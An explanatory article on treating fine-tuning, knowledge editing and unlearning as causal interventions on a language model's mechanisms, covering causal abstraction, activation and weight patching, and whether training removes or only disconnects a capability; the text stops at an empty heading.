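# Fine-tuning, knowledge editing and unlearning as interventions on a model's mechanisms

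## What does it mean to treat a weight change as an intervention on a mechanism?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, often billions of numbers set during training. Developers usually change the weights again after the first round of training. They fine-tune the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, edit it to correct a fact, or try to make it unlearn material it should not contain. They mostly judge the result by the model's answers.

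After a weight change, a model that no longer explains how to pick a lock may have lost the ability, or it may have kept the ability and learned to refuse. Its answers alone do not show which happened. Causal theory offers terms for describing the difference, because it treats an intervention as replacing one part of a system while leaving the other parts unchanged.

### Causal models and two kinds of intervention

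A structural causal model is a set of variables and equations. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) separates exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, from endogenous variables, each of which has an equation that computes its value from its direct causes. That equation is the variable's mechanism. Once the exogenous values are set, the equations determine all the other values. The model can also be used to work out what would happen if someone replaced one of the equations.

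A hard intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant, so the variable keeps one value whatever its causes are. A soft intervention puts in a different equation, which may still depend on those causes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which X is a digit from 0 to 9 and Y is true when X is greater than 5. Setting Y to true is a hard intervention, because Y no longer depends on X. Changing the rule to "true when X is at most 5" is a soft intervention, because Y still depends on X.

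In both of these papers, a hard intervention is a soft intervention whose new equation is constant. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) instead requires a soft intervention to leave the original causes with some influence, so neither kind includes the other. The first, broader definition suits neural networks better, since changing the weights can strengthen or weaken a dependence, or reduce it to zero.

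### A network written as equations

A neural network fits the definition with almost no work. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small one as three equations:

H₁ = f₁(X)
H₂ = f₂(H₁)
Y = f₃(H₂)

X is the input and the only exogenous variable. H₁ and H₂ are activations, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next, and Y is the output. The weights are part of the functions that compute H₁, H₂ and Y. In a basic layer, the function is a = φ(Wa′ + b). It multiplies the previous layer's activations a′ by a weight matrix W, adds a list of constants b (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) also treats this kind of layer as a structural equation.

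The weights are therefore part of the equations in this causal model, not variables, so changing a weight changes a mechanism. Massidda and colleagues motivate soft interventions with the example of increasing a network's weights, which alters its mechanisms without fixing any activation at a value. The causal model covers only the network's own computation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that such a model does not imply that the network has learned how causes work in the world.

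Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, and then a stack of layers updates that vector, each layer adding its output to what was already there. The running total at a token's position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention heads move information to each position from that position and earlier ones. The MLP block works on each position separately; it expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original size. After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the final vector into a score for every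 token in the vocabulary.

With r for the residual stream, and leaving out some normalisation steps, the equations that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give for layer k are:

r′ₖ = rₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(rₖ₋₁)
rₖ = r′ₖ + MLPₖ(r′ₖ)

The equations can be written for whole layers, single heads or single neurons, each treated as a variable with its own mechanism. Interpretability researchers often use "mechanism" more loosely. Barez and colleagues use it for whatever organisation of activations and transformations produces a behaviour, which may span many equations. Replacing an equation has an exact meaning, but "the mechanism for refusing" is not given as a single equation. Causal abstraction, a relation in which a simple causal model correctly predicts how a detailed one responds to interventions, is an attempt to connect the two uses of the word.

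### Changing one run and changing the model

Much of the evidence about mechanisms comes from activation patching, which replaces an internal activation in one run with the activation from another. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains it with three runs. The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" produces "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" produces "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the experimenter inserts the activation from the Eiffel Tower run at one layer and one token position. If the output moves towards "Paris", the inserted activation carried enough information, in that context, to shift the answer.

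In causal terms, this is a hard intervention on one variable during one run. The weights don't change, so the next prompt goes through the original model. A weight change, by contrast, changes the equation for every later prompt. Because a transformer uses the same weight matrices at every token position, altering a single weight changes the equation at every position of every text. An editor who wants to affect only prompts about the Colosseum has to find new weights that change the model's computation on those prompts and barely change it on others.

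The two operations coincide in the special case where an experimenter holds one unit at a constant c on every input. Asiaee proves that deleting the unit's outgoing weights and adding c times those weights to the next layer's bias reproduces this exactly. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Steering Works* that steering, which adds a fixed vector to an activation, is likewise equivalent to changing a bias. A change ΔW to a weight matrix, by contrast, shifts the layer's output by ΔW times the layer's input, so the shift depends on the input.

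In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show that, for small changes, adjusting the weights of an MLP block has nearly the same effect as adjusting the activations that enter it. The difference is a term from the block's last matrix, which an adjustment to the block's output can supply. But the two methods do not reach the same set of functions. Take a layer that outputs x + F(x), where F is the MLP block. Retraining the block's output matrix can reweight F(x) but cannot change x, while a linear adjustment after the layer acts on x and F(x) together.

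A successful patch thus does not reliably predict what a weight edit will do. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in an idealised model, patching any one of several components can flip a decision even when deleting any one of them from the weights does not. For example, suppose a model answers "yes" when the sum of two components is positive and "no" otherwise. On one prompt both components equal −1, and on another both equal 4. Copying one component from the second prompt into the first gives 4 − 1 = 3, so the answer flips to "yes". Deleting one component instead leaves −1, so the answer stays "no".

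Large networks can also compensate when a layer's output is replaced. McGrath and colleagues did this to single attention layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters and found that a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, partly making up for the loss, which they named the Hydra effect. The weights had not changed, so the later layer was computing the same function on different inputs. Experiments on activations can therefore fail to identify which weights matter. For this reason, *Weight Patching* (2026) tests the weights themselves by copying selected ones from one version of a model into another, and keeps activation patching as supporting evidence.

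### Fine-tuning, editing and unlearning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on example responses to prompts, adjusting the weights to make each token of a response more probable given the tokens before it. Safety fine-tuning trains a model to refuse harmful requests or otherwise behave as intended, using examples that include refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses a weighted sum of two losses, which are quantities that training reduces. It multiplies the loss for refusing harmful prompts by α and the loss for answering harmless ones by 1 − α. A larger α favours safety but may make the model less useful.

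Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. Before *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), developers commonly trained a separate reward model on human preferences and then applied reinforcement learning. DPO does without both. Its loss for one pair is

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen reference copy. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely training holds the model to the copy. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, so it can fall without the rejected response becoming impossible.

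The choice of examples matters a good deal. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a set of over 100,000 preference pairs built for writing, instruction following and safety. It reports that training the model towards refusals written by people made it refuse too often and forget other things, while training it towards refusals it had generated itself did not have these side effects.

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour dramatically. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) followed the Olmo 3 models through their released training stages. On SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, the rate of unsafe answers was 39.0% for the base model and 3.0% after SFT in the instruction-following branch. DPO then raised the rate, and it was 3.9% after the final reinforcement learning stage. These rates would be the same whether training had erased the ability to comply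 with unsafe requests or only suppressed it. The training losses don't settle which happened either, because SFT and DPO reward certain outputs regardless of which weight changes produce them.

Knowledge editing is a targeted weight change meant to replace one stored fact with another. Editing methods often change the MLP blocks because these seem to hold most of the facts a transformer has learned, as *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) notes. One well-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes a single MLP matrix by adding a correction built from two vectors. Counterfact, a dataset for testing such edits, contains prompts like "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", each with the true completion (baseball) and a false but plausible alternative. A successful edit makes the model give the alternative.

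Unlearning is a weight change meant to make a model behave as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge, such as someone's personal records or instructions for making a weapon. Because this definition concerns behaviour, a model can satisfy it in every ordinary conversation while its weights still hold the material. The model then has a latent capability, which is an ability that does not appear in ordinary use but that a small change to the model's input, activations or weights brings out.

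### Removing a mechanism or disconnecting it

A network of two equations is enough to show the difficulty:

h = 2x
y = h + 1

For x = 3, h is 6 and y is 7. Suppose a developer wants y to stop depending on x. They could replace the equation for h with h = 0, or they could keep h = 2x and replace the equation for y with y = 0h + 1. Each edit sets a single weight to zero and makes y equal 1 for every x.

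| At x = 3 | Original | Edit to h (h = 0) | Edit to y (y = 0h + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of h | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Value of y | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| y after patching in h = 6 from the original | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| y after restoring y = h + 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 |

The edited networks give the same y for every x, so telling them apart requires looking inside. After the edit to y, the network still computes h = 6, and restoring one downstream weight returns y to 7. After the edit to h, the same repair has no effect, because the network no longer doubles x. The patching row shows the opposite pattern. Setting h to 6 returns y to 7 after the edit to h, but has no effect after the edit to y, because that network already computes h = 6 and ignores it. The two edits would also have different effects on any other variable that uses h. If the network also contained z = h + 5, the edit to h would lower z from 11 to 5,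 while the edit to y would leave it at 11.

The important difference between the two edits is where they fall in the chain. The distinction between hard and soft interventions does not capture this, because 0h + 1 is a constant and so both edits are hard under the broader definition, one on h and the other on y. With a softer edit, such as y = 0.1h + 1, the output at x = 3 would be 1.6, and h would still have a small effect on it.

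In this example, each edit can be undone by changing one number. In a language model, h might stand for a computation that long training built up across many layers, and the edit to y for a slight adjustment near the output. Rebuilding the computation would then take far more training than reversing the adjustment, so researchers measure how little training it takes to restore a suppressed behaviour. A real network also has no variable labelled h, and several components may carry the same information, so deleting one leaves the others working. When a model stops giving an answer after fine-tuning, editing or unlearning, either edit in the table could be the explanation, so we can't tell from the missing answer alone whether the weight change removed the mechanism behind it or disconnected that mechanism from the output.

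## Can formal causal models describe what training does to a network?

Any change to a network's weights is a soft intervention on the equations that contain them, whether it comes from random damage to a matrix or careful safety training, so calling it an intervention doesn't explain what it did. Geiger and colleagues similarly argue that anyone with access to a network's weights and activation functions already has every causal fact about it, but still doesn't understand how it reaches its answers. A causal description of a weight change is informative only if it also holds in a simpler model, with variables such as "the request is harmful" and "the model refuses", where training has changed one equation and left the others alone.

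### When a simpler model describes a network

Causal abstraction gives the conditions for this. Take a low-level model L, whose variables are the network's neurons, and a high-level model H with only a few variables. An alignment gives each variable in H its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups, and sets aside the neurons that H ignores. It also translates each group's activations into a value of the matching high-level variable. Write τ for the translation of a complete state of the network, and ω for the translation of interventions. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

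τ(state of L after i) = state of H after ω(i)

Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out in H.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task on two pairs of shapes, where the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. H computes Y₁ (whether the first pair matches) and Y₂ (whether the second does), then checks whether Y₁ and Y₂ agree. They built a small network by hand in which four neurons correspond to Y₁ and another four to Y₂. For the input square, square, triangle, pentagon, Y₁ is true and Y₂ is false, so the answer is "false". If the Y₂ neurons are then given their activations from a run whose second pair does match, the answer should flip to "true" according to H, and it does. A network that had memorised the right answers could be just as accurate and still fail this test.

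This copying is activation patching, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions on which the network and H give the same output. When the copied activations come from the same input, this measure reduces to ordinary accuracy. A fine-tuned model could therefore keep its ordinary accuracy on a task while its interchange intervention accuracy falls, which would be evidence that it no longer solves the task the way H describes.

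Real networks rarely fit a simple model perfectly, so there is also a graded version. It needs a measure of distance between states, a probability distribution over interventions and a statistic such as the mean. These choices matter for safety because the mean distance over typical prompts can be small even when H fails on the few prompts that get round a refusal. Taking the largest distance over all interventions, as an earlier definition does, would expose those failures, but nobody can check every intervention on a large model.

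### Replacing a mechanism and transforming it

Hard and soft interventions both discard the old equation. Fine-tuning adds a change ΔW to the existing weights, so its result depends on what those weights were. Geiger and colleagues extend the theory to such operations, which they call interventionals and which take an old mechanism and return a new one. One of their examples sets a single digit of a number. Setting the tens digit to 7 turns 345 into 375 and 912 into 972, and the old equation still supplies the other digits.

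When hard interventions act on different variables, their order makes no difference, and when they act on the same variable, only the later one has an effect. Soft interventions on single variables follow the same rules in this theory, but interventionals do not always. For example, reversing a true-or-false output twice restores the original. Adding the same ΔW twice gives W + 2ΔW, so the second update does not replace the first. A second round of fine-tuning likewise builds on the weights left by the first.

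Interventionals include every function from one model to another with the same variables, so calling fine-tuning an interventional is as uninformative as calling it a soft intervention. Geiger and colleagues therefore single out intervention algebras, which are sets of interventionals that do follow the two rules. The digit-setting operations form one such algebra, and each acts like a hard intervention on a hidden variable, the digit. To describe a weight update this way, one would have to find a hidden variable that the update sets while the other variables keep their old mechanisms.

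### Two descriptions of one change

Suppose the high-level causal model H describes a network well, and someone then changes the network's weights. Massidda and colleagues prove what the corresponding change in H must be, if there is one. To find that change, one chooses values for the high-level causes, picks any low-level values that translate into them, runs the altered low-level equations and translates the result back.

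Their example is a circuit that adds two bits. The low-level model has a carry bit and a sum bit, and H stores the total as a single number, Y₃ = Y₁ + Y₂. Fixing the sum bit at 1 is a hard intervention on the circuit. In H, the equation becomes Y₃ = 2Y₁Y₂ + 1, which gives 1 for 0 + 0 and 3 for 1 + 1. The total still depends on the inputs, so the intervention is soft in H. Conversely, if H records only whether a number is even, doubling the number is soft in the low-level model but hard in H, because the result is always even. Deleting a neuron may therefore change a high-level variable's equation without fixing its value, and a slight retraining may fix a high-level variable at one value.

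The procedure has to give the same answer whichever low-level values one picks, but it can give different ones. Suppose H again records only whether a number is even, and the altered equation halves the number and rounds down. Both 2 and 4 are even, but 2 becomes 1, which is odd, and 4 becomes 2, which is even, so no rule based only on evenness can describe the change. Similarly, fine-tuning could make a model's refusals depend on a detail that H omits, such as the language of the request. No intervention on H would then capture what training did, and researchers would need a different H.

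More than one high-level description can also fit the same change. In another example from Massidda and colleagues, X₁ and X₂ are integers that are never both odd, whatever the input, and someone changes a third variable's equation to X₃ = X₁ + X₂. H tracks only whether each variable is even, so two different rules describe the new X₃ equally well.

| X₁ | X₂ | Is X₁ + X₂ even? | Rule A: are X₁ and X₂ both even or both odd? | Rule B: are both even? |
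|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | yes | yes | yes |
| even | odd | no | no | no |
| odd | even | no | no | no |
| odd | odd (never occurs) | yes | yes | no |

The rules differ only in the last row, which no input produces. Massidda and colleagues prove that this ambiguity arises whenever two high-level interventions on a variable agree on every input and have the same range of possible outputs. They remove it by requiring the two models to agree on every combination of internal values, including those that no input produces. Setting X₁ and X₂ both to 1 gives a sum of 2, which is even, so only rule A meets this requirement.

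A state that never occurs now can still matter, because a later weight change can alter the equation for X₁ so that both numbers are sometimes odd, and the two rules then predict different results. This is relevant to a developer who wants to know how a safety-trained model will respond to more fine-tuning. But the stricter condition is hard to test in a language model, because forcing activations into combinations that no text produces may yield behaviour with no clear meaning. In practice, Geiger and colleagues translate only those activations that some input produces.

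Geiger and colleagues let a soft intervention's replacement equation depend on new causes, while Massidda and colleagues do not. The looser definition suits fine-tuning better, because training can make a refusal depend on wording that previously had no effect on it.

### Do mechanisms change independently?

A high-level description is most useful if changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) includes this in its principle of independent causal mechanisms, which also says that knowing the other mechanisms gives no information about that one. The paper's example is altitude and temperature at weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both because the physics is the same.

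From this they derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. Write the joint distribution of the variables as a product with one factor for each mechanism:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | causes of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ)

The hypothesis is that a small change in the distribution usually affects only a few of these factors. If the distribution is instead split into factors that do not follow the causal structure, many may change together. For example, the distribution of altitude given temperature would also differ between the two countries.

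Both ideas concern the processes that generate data, and whether they hold for a network in training is a separate question. A tiny network shows why they might not:

h = w₁x
y = w₂h

Let x = 1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, so that y = 6, and use the loss y²/2 to train the network to output 0. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss, which is w₂y = 18 for w₁ and w₁y = 12 for w₂. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights become 1.82 and 2.88. Changing either weight alone could have brought the output to 0, but gradient descent changes both, and the size of each step depends on the other weight.

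Training also makes the weights informative about each other. When the steps are very small, w₂² − w₁² keeps its starting value, here 5, so the starting weights and the current w₂ determine w₁ up to its sign. This network therefore violates both parts of the principle during training. Once training stops, an experimenter can again change w₁ without changing w₂, but the weights' values before that change still reflect their joint training.

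Training on the same data with the same loss can either remove an upstream computation or only disconnect it from the output, depending on the starting weights. With these starting weights, w₁ goes to 0 and w₂ settles at √5, or about 2.24. If the starting values are swapped, w₂ goes to 0 and w₁ settles at 2.24. The network then still computes h = 2.24x, but its output no longer depends on h, as with the edit to y in the earlier two-equation example.

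Training can be sparse even when it moves every weight, because a change can be sparse in one description and dense in another, as Schölkopf and colleagues point out. When a finger moves and knocks over a cube, only a few causal variables change, but many pixels do. Similarly, fine-tuning might shift billions of weights slightly and change a single high-level rule, while an edit to one matrix could change many rules if they all use that matrix. The number of altered weights therefore doesn't show whether mechanisms are independent. A better test is whether the model's other answers stay the same, and the ripple effects of knowledge editing are evidence that they often don't.

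Schölkopf and colleagues suggest using the hypothesis to help find causal variables, by looking for those in which changes are sparse. This risks circularity, because a researcher who chooses variables this way after seeing a weight change has selected them to make that change sparse, and cannot count the sparseness as a discovery. The variables need to come from separate evidence, or at least predict the effects of other weight changes.

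### Can single neurons serve as variables?

Single neurons with clear roles would be the easiest separate evidence to use. If most neurons had one main role, researchers could more often match a high-level variable to its own group of neurons, as the basic form of causal abstraction requires. However, clear roles would not make weight changes local. If a neuron had one role when its activation was positive and another when it was negative, both would depend on the same incoming weights, so an edit aimed at one could disturb the other. A neuron with one role may also be only one of many that contribute to a concept.

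Geiger and colleagues regard this last case as typical. They note that two common methods for finding features, distributed alignment search and sparse autoencoders, produce features that spread across overlapping sets of neurons. Distributed alignment search looks for directions in a layer's activations that behave like a given high-level variable. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

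Their small example shows what goes wrong when an experimenter ignores this. A model computes whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. It rotates the inputs by 20 degrees before storing them in two neurons, so each neuron holds a mixture of the two. When both inputs are 1, the neurons hold about 1.28 and 0.60. Setting the first neuron to 0 and rotating back gives −0.20 for x₁ and 0.56 for x₂, so intervening on one neuron changes both inputs. An experimenter who first undoes the rotation can set either input alone.

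Even if most neurons had one main function, most concepts could still depend on many neurons. The overlap between concepts matters more for predicting an edit's effects than whether each neuron is easy to label.

### Treating mechanisms as variables

In the models so far, the weights have been part of the equations and have had no causes. But training data and objectives cause the weights to have the values they do. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses mechanised causal models, which can represent this. In these models, every ordinary variable has an extra parent, called a mechanism variable, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its other causes. Mechanism variables can also have causes, including other mechanism variables.

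In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares and chooses left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If an experimenter lowers that probability to 0.1 for many rounds, the mouse learns to go left, so its decision rule has responded to a change in another mechanism. If the experimenter moves the cheese in a single round without the mouse's knowledge, the outcome changes but the decision rule does not.

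*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) builds the same kind of model for several players. Each player's decision rule can depend on the other players' rules as well as on the game, so there can be more than one stable solution. The tiny network above resembles such a game because each of its two weights affects how the other changes, and training can end with either one at 0.

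Kenton and colleagues developed their version to identify agents, which they define roughly as systems that would adapt if their actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a reinforcement learning process usually counts as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the trained policy usually doesn't because its weights are frozen. Applying the idea to fine-tuning and editing is a natural extension of their work. Activations become the ordinary variables, weights become the mechanism variables, and the data and objective become causes of the weights.

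| Intervention | What the experimenter sets | What responds |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | One activation in one run | Later activations in that run |
| Direct weight edit | Selected weights | Activations in later runs; the other weights stay fixed |
| New data or a new objective | The conditions of training | All trainable weights, then activations in later runs |

Knowledge editing with ROME and weight patching belong in the middle row, and safety fine-tuning belongs in the last. If a direct edit and a training run end with identical weights, the resulting models behave identically, but the question "what if this layer had not changed?" has a different answer for each. After a direct edit, restoring the layer's old weights gives the answer. After training, restoring them shows how much the layer's new weights contribute to the finished model, but not what would have happened if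 the developer had frozen the layer from the start, because the other layers would have learned something else.

In the tiny network trained from w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, restoring the old w₁ alongside the trained w₂ gives y = 2 × 2.24 = 4.47, which suggests that the change to w₁ was essential. But if the developer had frozen w₁ at 2 before training, w₂ would have gone to 0 and y would still have reached 0. A developer can therefore use patching to correctly identify which weights a finished model relies on and still be misled about which weights to freeze or protect in the next training run.

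Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that links between mechanism variables violate the assumption of independent mechanisms. They conclude that this assumption does not apply to an agent's decision rule, and they give data generated by reinforcement learning agents during training as a likely example. Their approach also requires a clear procedure for measuring and setting each mechanism variable. Individual weights meet this requirement, but "the refusal mechanism" does not until someone specifies which weights or activations it covers.

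### When a weight update looks like an activation shift

The distinction between changing a mechanism and changing the values that pass through it can also blur. As the previous section explained, small changes to the weights of an MLP block have nearly the same effect as small changes to its input. The derivation by Adila and colleagues shows where the match comes from. They analyse the gated block found in most current language models, which computes

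W_d ( φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h )

where h is the input, φ is a nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Shifting the input by Δh changes the two inner products by W_g Δh and W_u Δh. Updating the weights changes them by ΔW_g h and ΔW_u h. These terms then pass through the rest of the formula in the same way, which leaves only the change to W_d unmatched.

The match is only one of form. Even for small changes, a single shift Δh can reproduce a given weight update exactly only if it satisfies both W_g Δh = ΔW_g h and W_u Δh = ΔW_u h. The block usually expands its input to a larger size, so there are more equations than entries in Δh, and they may have no solution. The approximation also leaves out terms that grow with the square of the change, so it is of little use for large updates.

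Adila and colleagues trained activation shifts that vary with the input, applied where each block's output rejoins the residual stream. Across tasks and models, average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9% of that from fine-tuning every weight, with only 0.04% as many trained parameters. Training shifts and weights together improved on either method alone by up to 3.8%, provided a constraint kept the two from learning the same thing.

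The near-equal accuracy means that developers can often get the benefits of fine-tuning by adding a small learned correction to otherwise unchanged computations. This weakens any argument that a large change in behaviour must reflect a large change in the underlying mechanisms. Ordinary fine-tuning may still work differently inside the model, since two models can get similar scores for different reasons.

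### Comparing models by what they ignore

Another way to compare models' mechanisms is to change the inputs and see which changes raise the loss. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) assume that independent factors, such as an object's shape and its background, generate each image. A model is invariant to a factor if randomising that factor does not raise its loss. Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same factors.

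They relate this to the geometry of the weights. Two trained models with weights θ₁ and θ₂ are linearly connected if the loss never rises above a straight-line blend of the two models' losses along the path

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, with t from 0 to 1

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two models are not linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordered neurons, they are mechanistically dissimilar. They show this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger image classifiers. The converse does not hold, because some models that rely on different factors are linearly connected.

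The conjecture matters here because fine-tuned models often stay linearly connected to the original model, which may mean that their mechanisms have barely changed. To test this, Lubana and colleagues added a small box to images from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, and used the box's position to indicate the class. They trained a network on data in which 90% of the images had the box, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without it. The table gives the accuracy afterwards, in per cent. The last column counts an answer as correct if it matches the class indicated by the box, so a high score means that the network still relies on the box.

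| Fine-tuning | No box | Box indicates the class | Box in a random position | Box kept, image replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small learning rate | 64.7 | 97.9 | 15.3 | 90.7 |
| Medium learning rate | 67.2 | 95.4 | 49.6 | 46.6 |
| Connectivity-based | 67.9 | 72.5 | 68.1 | 13.1 |

After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, the network did reasonably well on clean images but still followed the box almost every time one appeared, so testing only on clean images could have missed the problem. A medium learning rate reduced this dependence but did not eliminate it. Lubana and colleagues' connectivity-based method pushes the weights away from any region linearly connected to the original model and trains the network to represent images similarly with and without the box. It removed most of the dependence in this experiment, but in a harder version with 100 classes the network still followed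 the box 46.0% of the time.

These are small image classifiers with an artificial cue, and the experimenters knew in advance which factor to vary. Nobody has a complete list of the factors that might bring back a language model's harmful answers. The definition also depends only on how a model's loss responds to changes in its input, so the two edits in the earlier two-equation example count as mechanistically similar, even though only one removes the computation of h.

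## How can researchers tell which mechanism a weight change altered?

Researchers who have the weights of both the base and trained models can move parts of one into the other, as well as compare how the two respond to changed inputs. If a part from the trained model gives the base model the new behaviour, that part is sufficient for the behaviour. If restoring the base version of a part makes the trained model lose the behaviour, the trained version of that part is necessary for it. Each conclusion assumes that the rest of the model stays unchanged.

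### Copying activations between models

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) investigated why training a model on arithmetic had made it better at an unrelated task. Each prompt listed the contents of seven boxes, in sentences like "The apple is in box F", and the model had to complete a final sentence about one of the boxes. Llama-7B got 66% right, while two versions of it fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, got 82%.

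Prakash and colleagues worked back from the output of Llama-7B and found four groups of attention heads, 72 heads in total, that perform the task. One group appears to gather information from each box's sentence, a second works out the position of the right object, a third passes this position to the end of the prompt, and the last uses it to fetch the object. The researchers then ran each model with only these 72 heads working normally, replacing every other head's output with its average and leaving the MLP blocks in place.

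| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (base model) | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored close to 0. The original heads therefore still account for most of the models' performance after fine-tuning, but not for all of the improvement. A new search in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B found 175 heads, roughly the original set plus a hundred more with the same functions.

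To find where the improvement came from, the researchers ran Llama-7B and a fine-tuned version on the same prompt and copied attention head outputs from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying the outputs of the fetching heads alone was enough to raise Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' full accuracy. But the fetching heads come last and depend on what earlier heads and layers supply, so training may have changed those earlier components instead.

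A small network shows how this happens:

h = w₁x
g = h
y = w₂g

Both weights start at 1. Training raises w₁ to 2, which raises the output for x = 1 from 1 to 2. Copying the activation g = 2 from the trained network into the base network also gives an output of 2, so activation patching attributes the whole change to g. But the equation for g is the same in both networks, so copying g's weights into the base network would leave the output at 1.

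The same difficulty affects *Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025), a study of preference tuning that compared Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 pairs of responses that people had ranked. Chaudhury replaced the base model's hidden states with the tuned model's, one layer at a time, and measured how much this raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the other. The middle layers had the largest effect, while random noise had almost none. Chaudhury concludes that preference tuning works through a few middle layers. But a layer's hidden state usually includes everything the earlier layers have added to the residual stream, so the middle layers may only be where the accumulated difference is easiest for the remaining layers to use.

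Other results in the study weaken the conclusion further. Copying base activations into the tuned model made little difference, which suggests that no single layer's tuned state was necessary. Layer 8 stood out in a regression that related each layer's effect to the distance between the two models' activations, but its coefficient was −0.18, so larger distances went with smaller gains. The study also says in one place that the tuned model was trained with DPO and in another that it was trained with supervised fine-tuning. Because the study covers only one pair of small models, it is weak evidence about where preference tuning acts.

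### Copying weights

Weight patching copies the weights of one component c, such as an attention head or a single MLP neuron, from the trained model into the base model. Call the result M_c:

weights of M_c = trained weights in c, base weights everywhere else

*Weight Patching* scores each component by how much of the difference between the models this restores:

E(c) = average over prompts of [F(M_c) − F(M_base)] / [F(M_trained) − F(M_base)]

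F is any measure on which the two models differ. A component scores 0 if copying it leaves F unchanged and 1 if copying it removes the whole difference. In the small network, with the output y as F, w₁ scores (2 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 1 and the weights of g score 0.

The experiments concern instructions such as "write in capital letters". The researchers averaged the difference between the trained model's activations with and without the instruction to get a direction, and defined F as the similarity between this direction and the activation at one chosen layer and position. The probability of one token would be a poor choice for F because a model has to follow these instructions throughout its response. Only six types of instruction in their benchmark gave a direction reliable enough to use, so the results may not extend to the other types.

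Testing every neuron this way is slow. For a model with 13 billion parameters it took about 20 days on three graphics cards. A first-order approximation replaces the numerator of the score with

Σ Δθₚ × ∂F/∂θₚ

where the sum runs over the weights in c, Δθₚ is how far training moved weight p, and ∂F/∂θₚ is the slope of F with respect to that weight in the base model. Because one calculation gives the slopes for all weights, this took 28 seconds. The cost is accuracy. The exact and approximate methods agreed on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in a 3-billion-parameter model, but on only 49% in the 13-billion-parameter one. Researchers can confirm the approximation's candidates with exact tests, but they won't find the neurons it missed.

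On the capital-letters task, copying activations pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed mainly to neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of those heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little, so they were necessary but not sufficient. The early neurons did better on both tests. *Weight Patching* concludes that the early neurons hold the change and the heads collect and route its results. Tracing back from the 20 most important heads partly supported this. On average, weight patching had also selected about half of the neurons found this way, but only 35% across all six tasks.

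The choice of weights to copy also affects what weight patching can find. In the experiments, researchers copied only the query and output weights of attention heads, because several heads share the other weights in many models. This method would therefore miss a change in the shared weights. Scores for single components can also miss joint effects. Suppose training raises both w₁ and w₂ in the small network from 1 to 2, which raises the output from 1 to 4. Copying either weight alone gives 2, a score of one third. The last third appears only when both weights change together. Similarly, disabling a fairly small group of the early neurons caused a sudden collapse, although no single neuron was responsible.

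### The four-cell test

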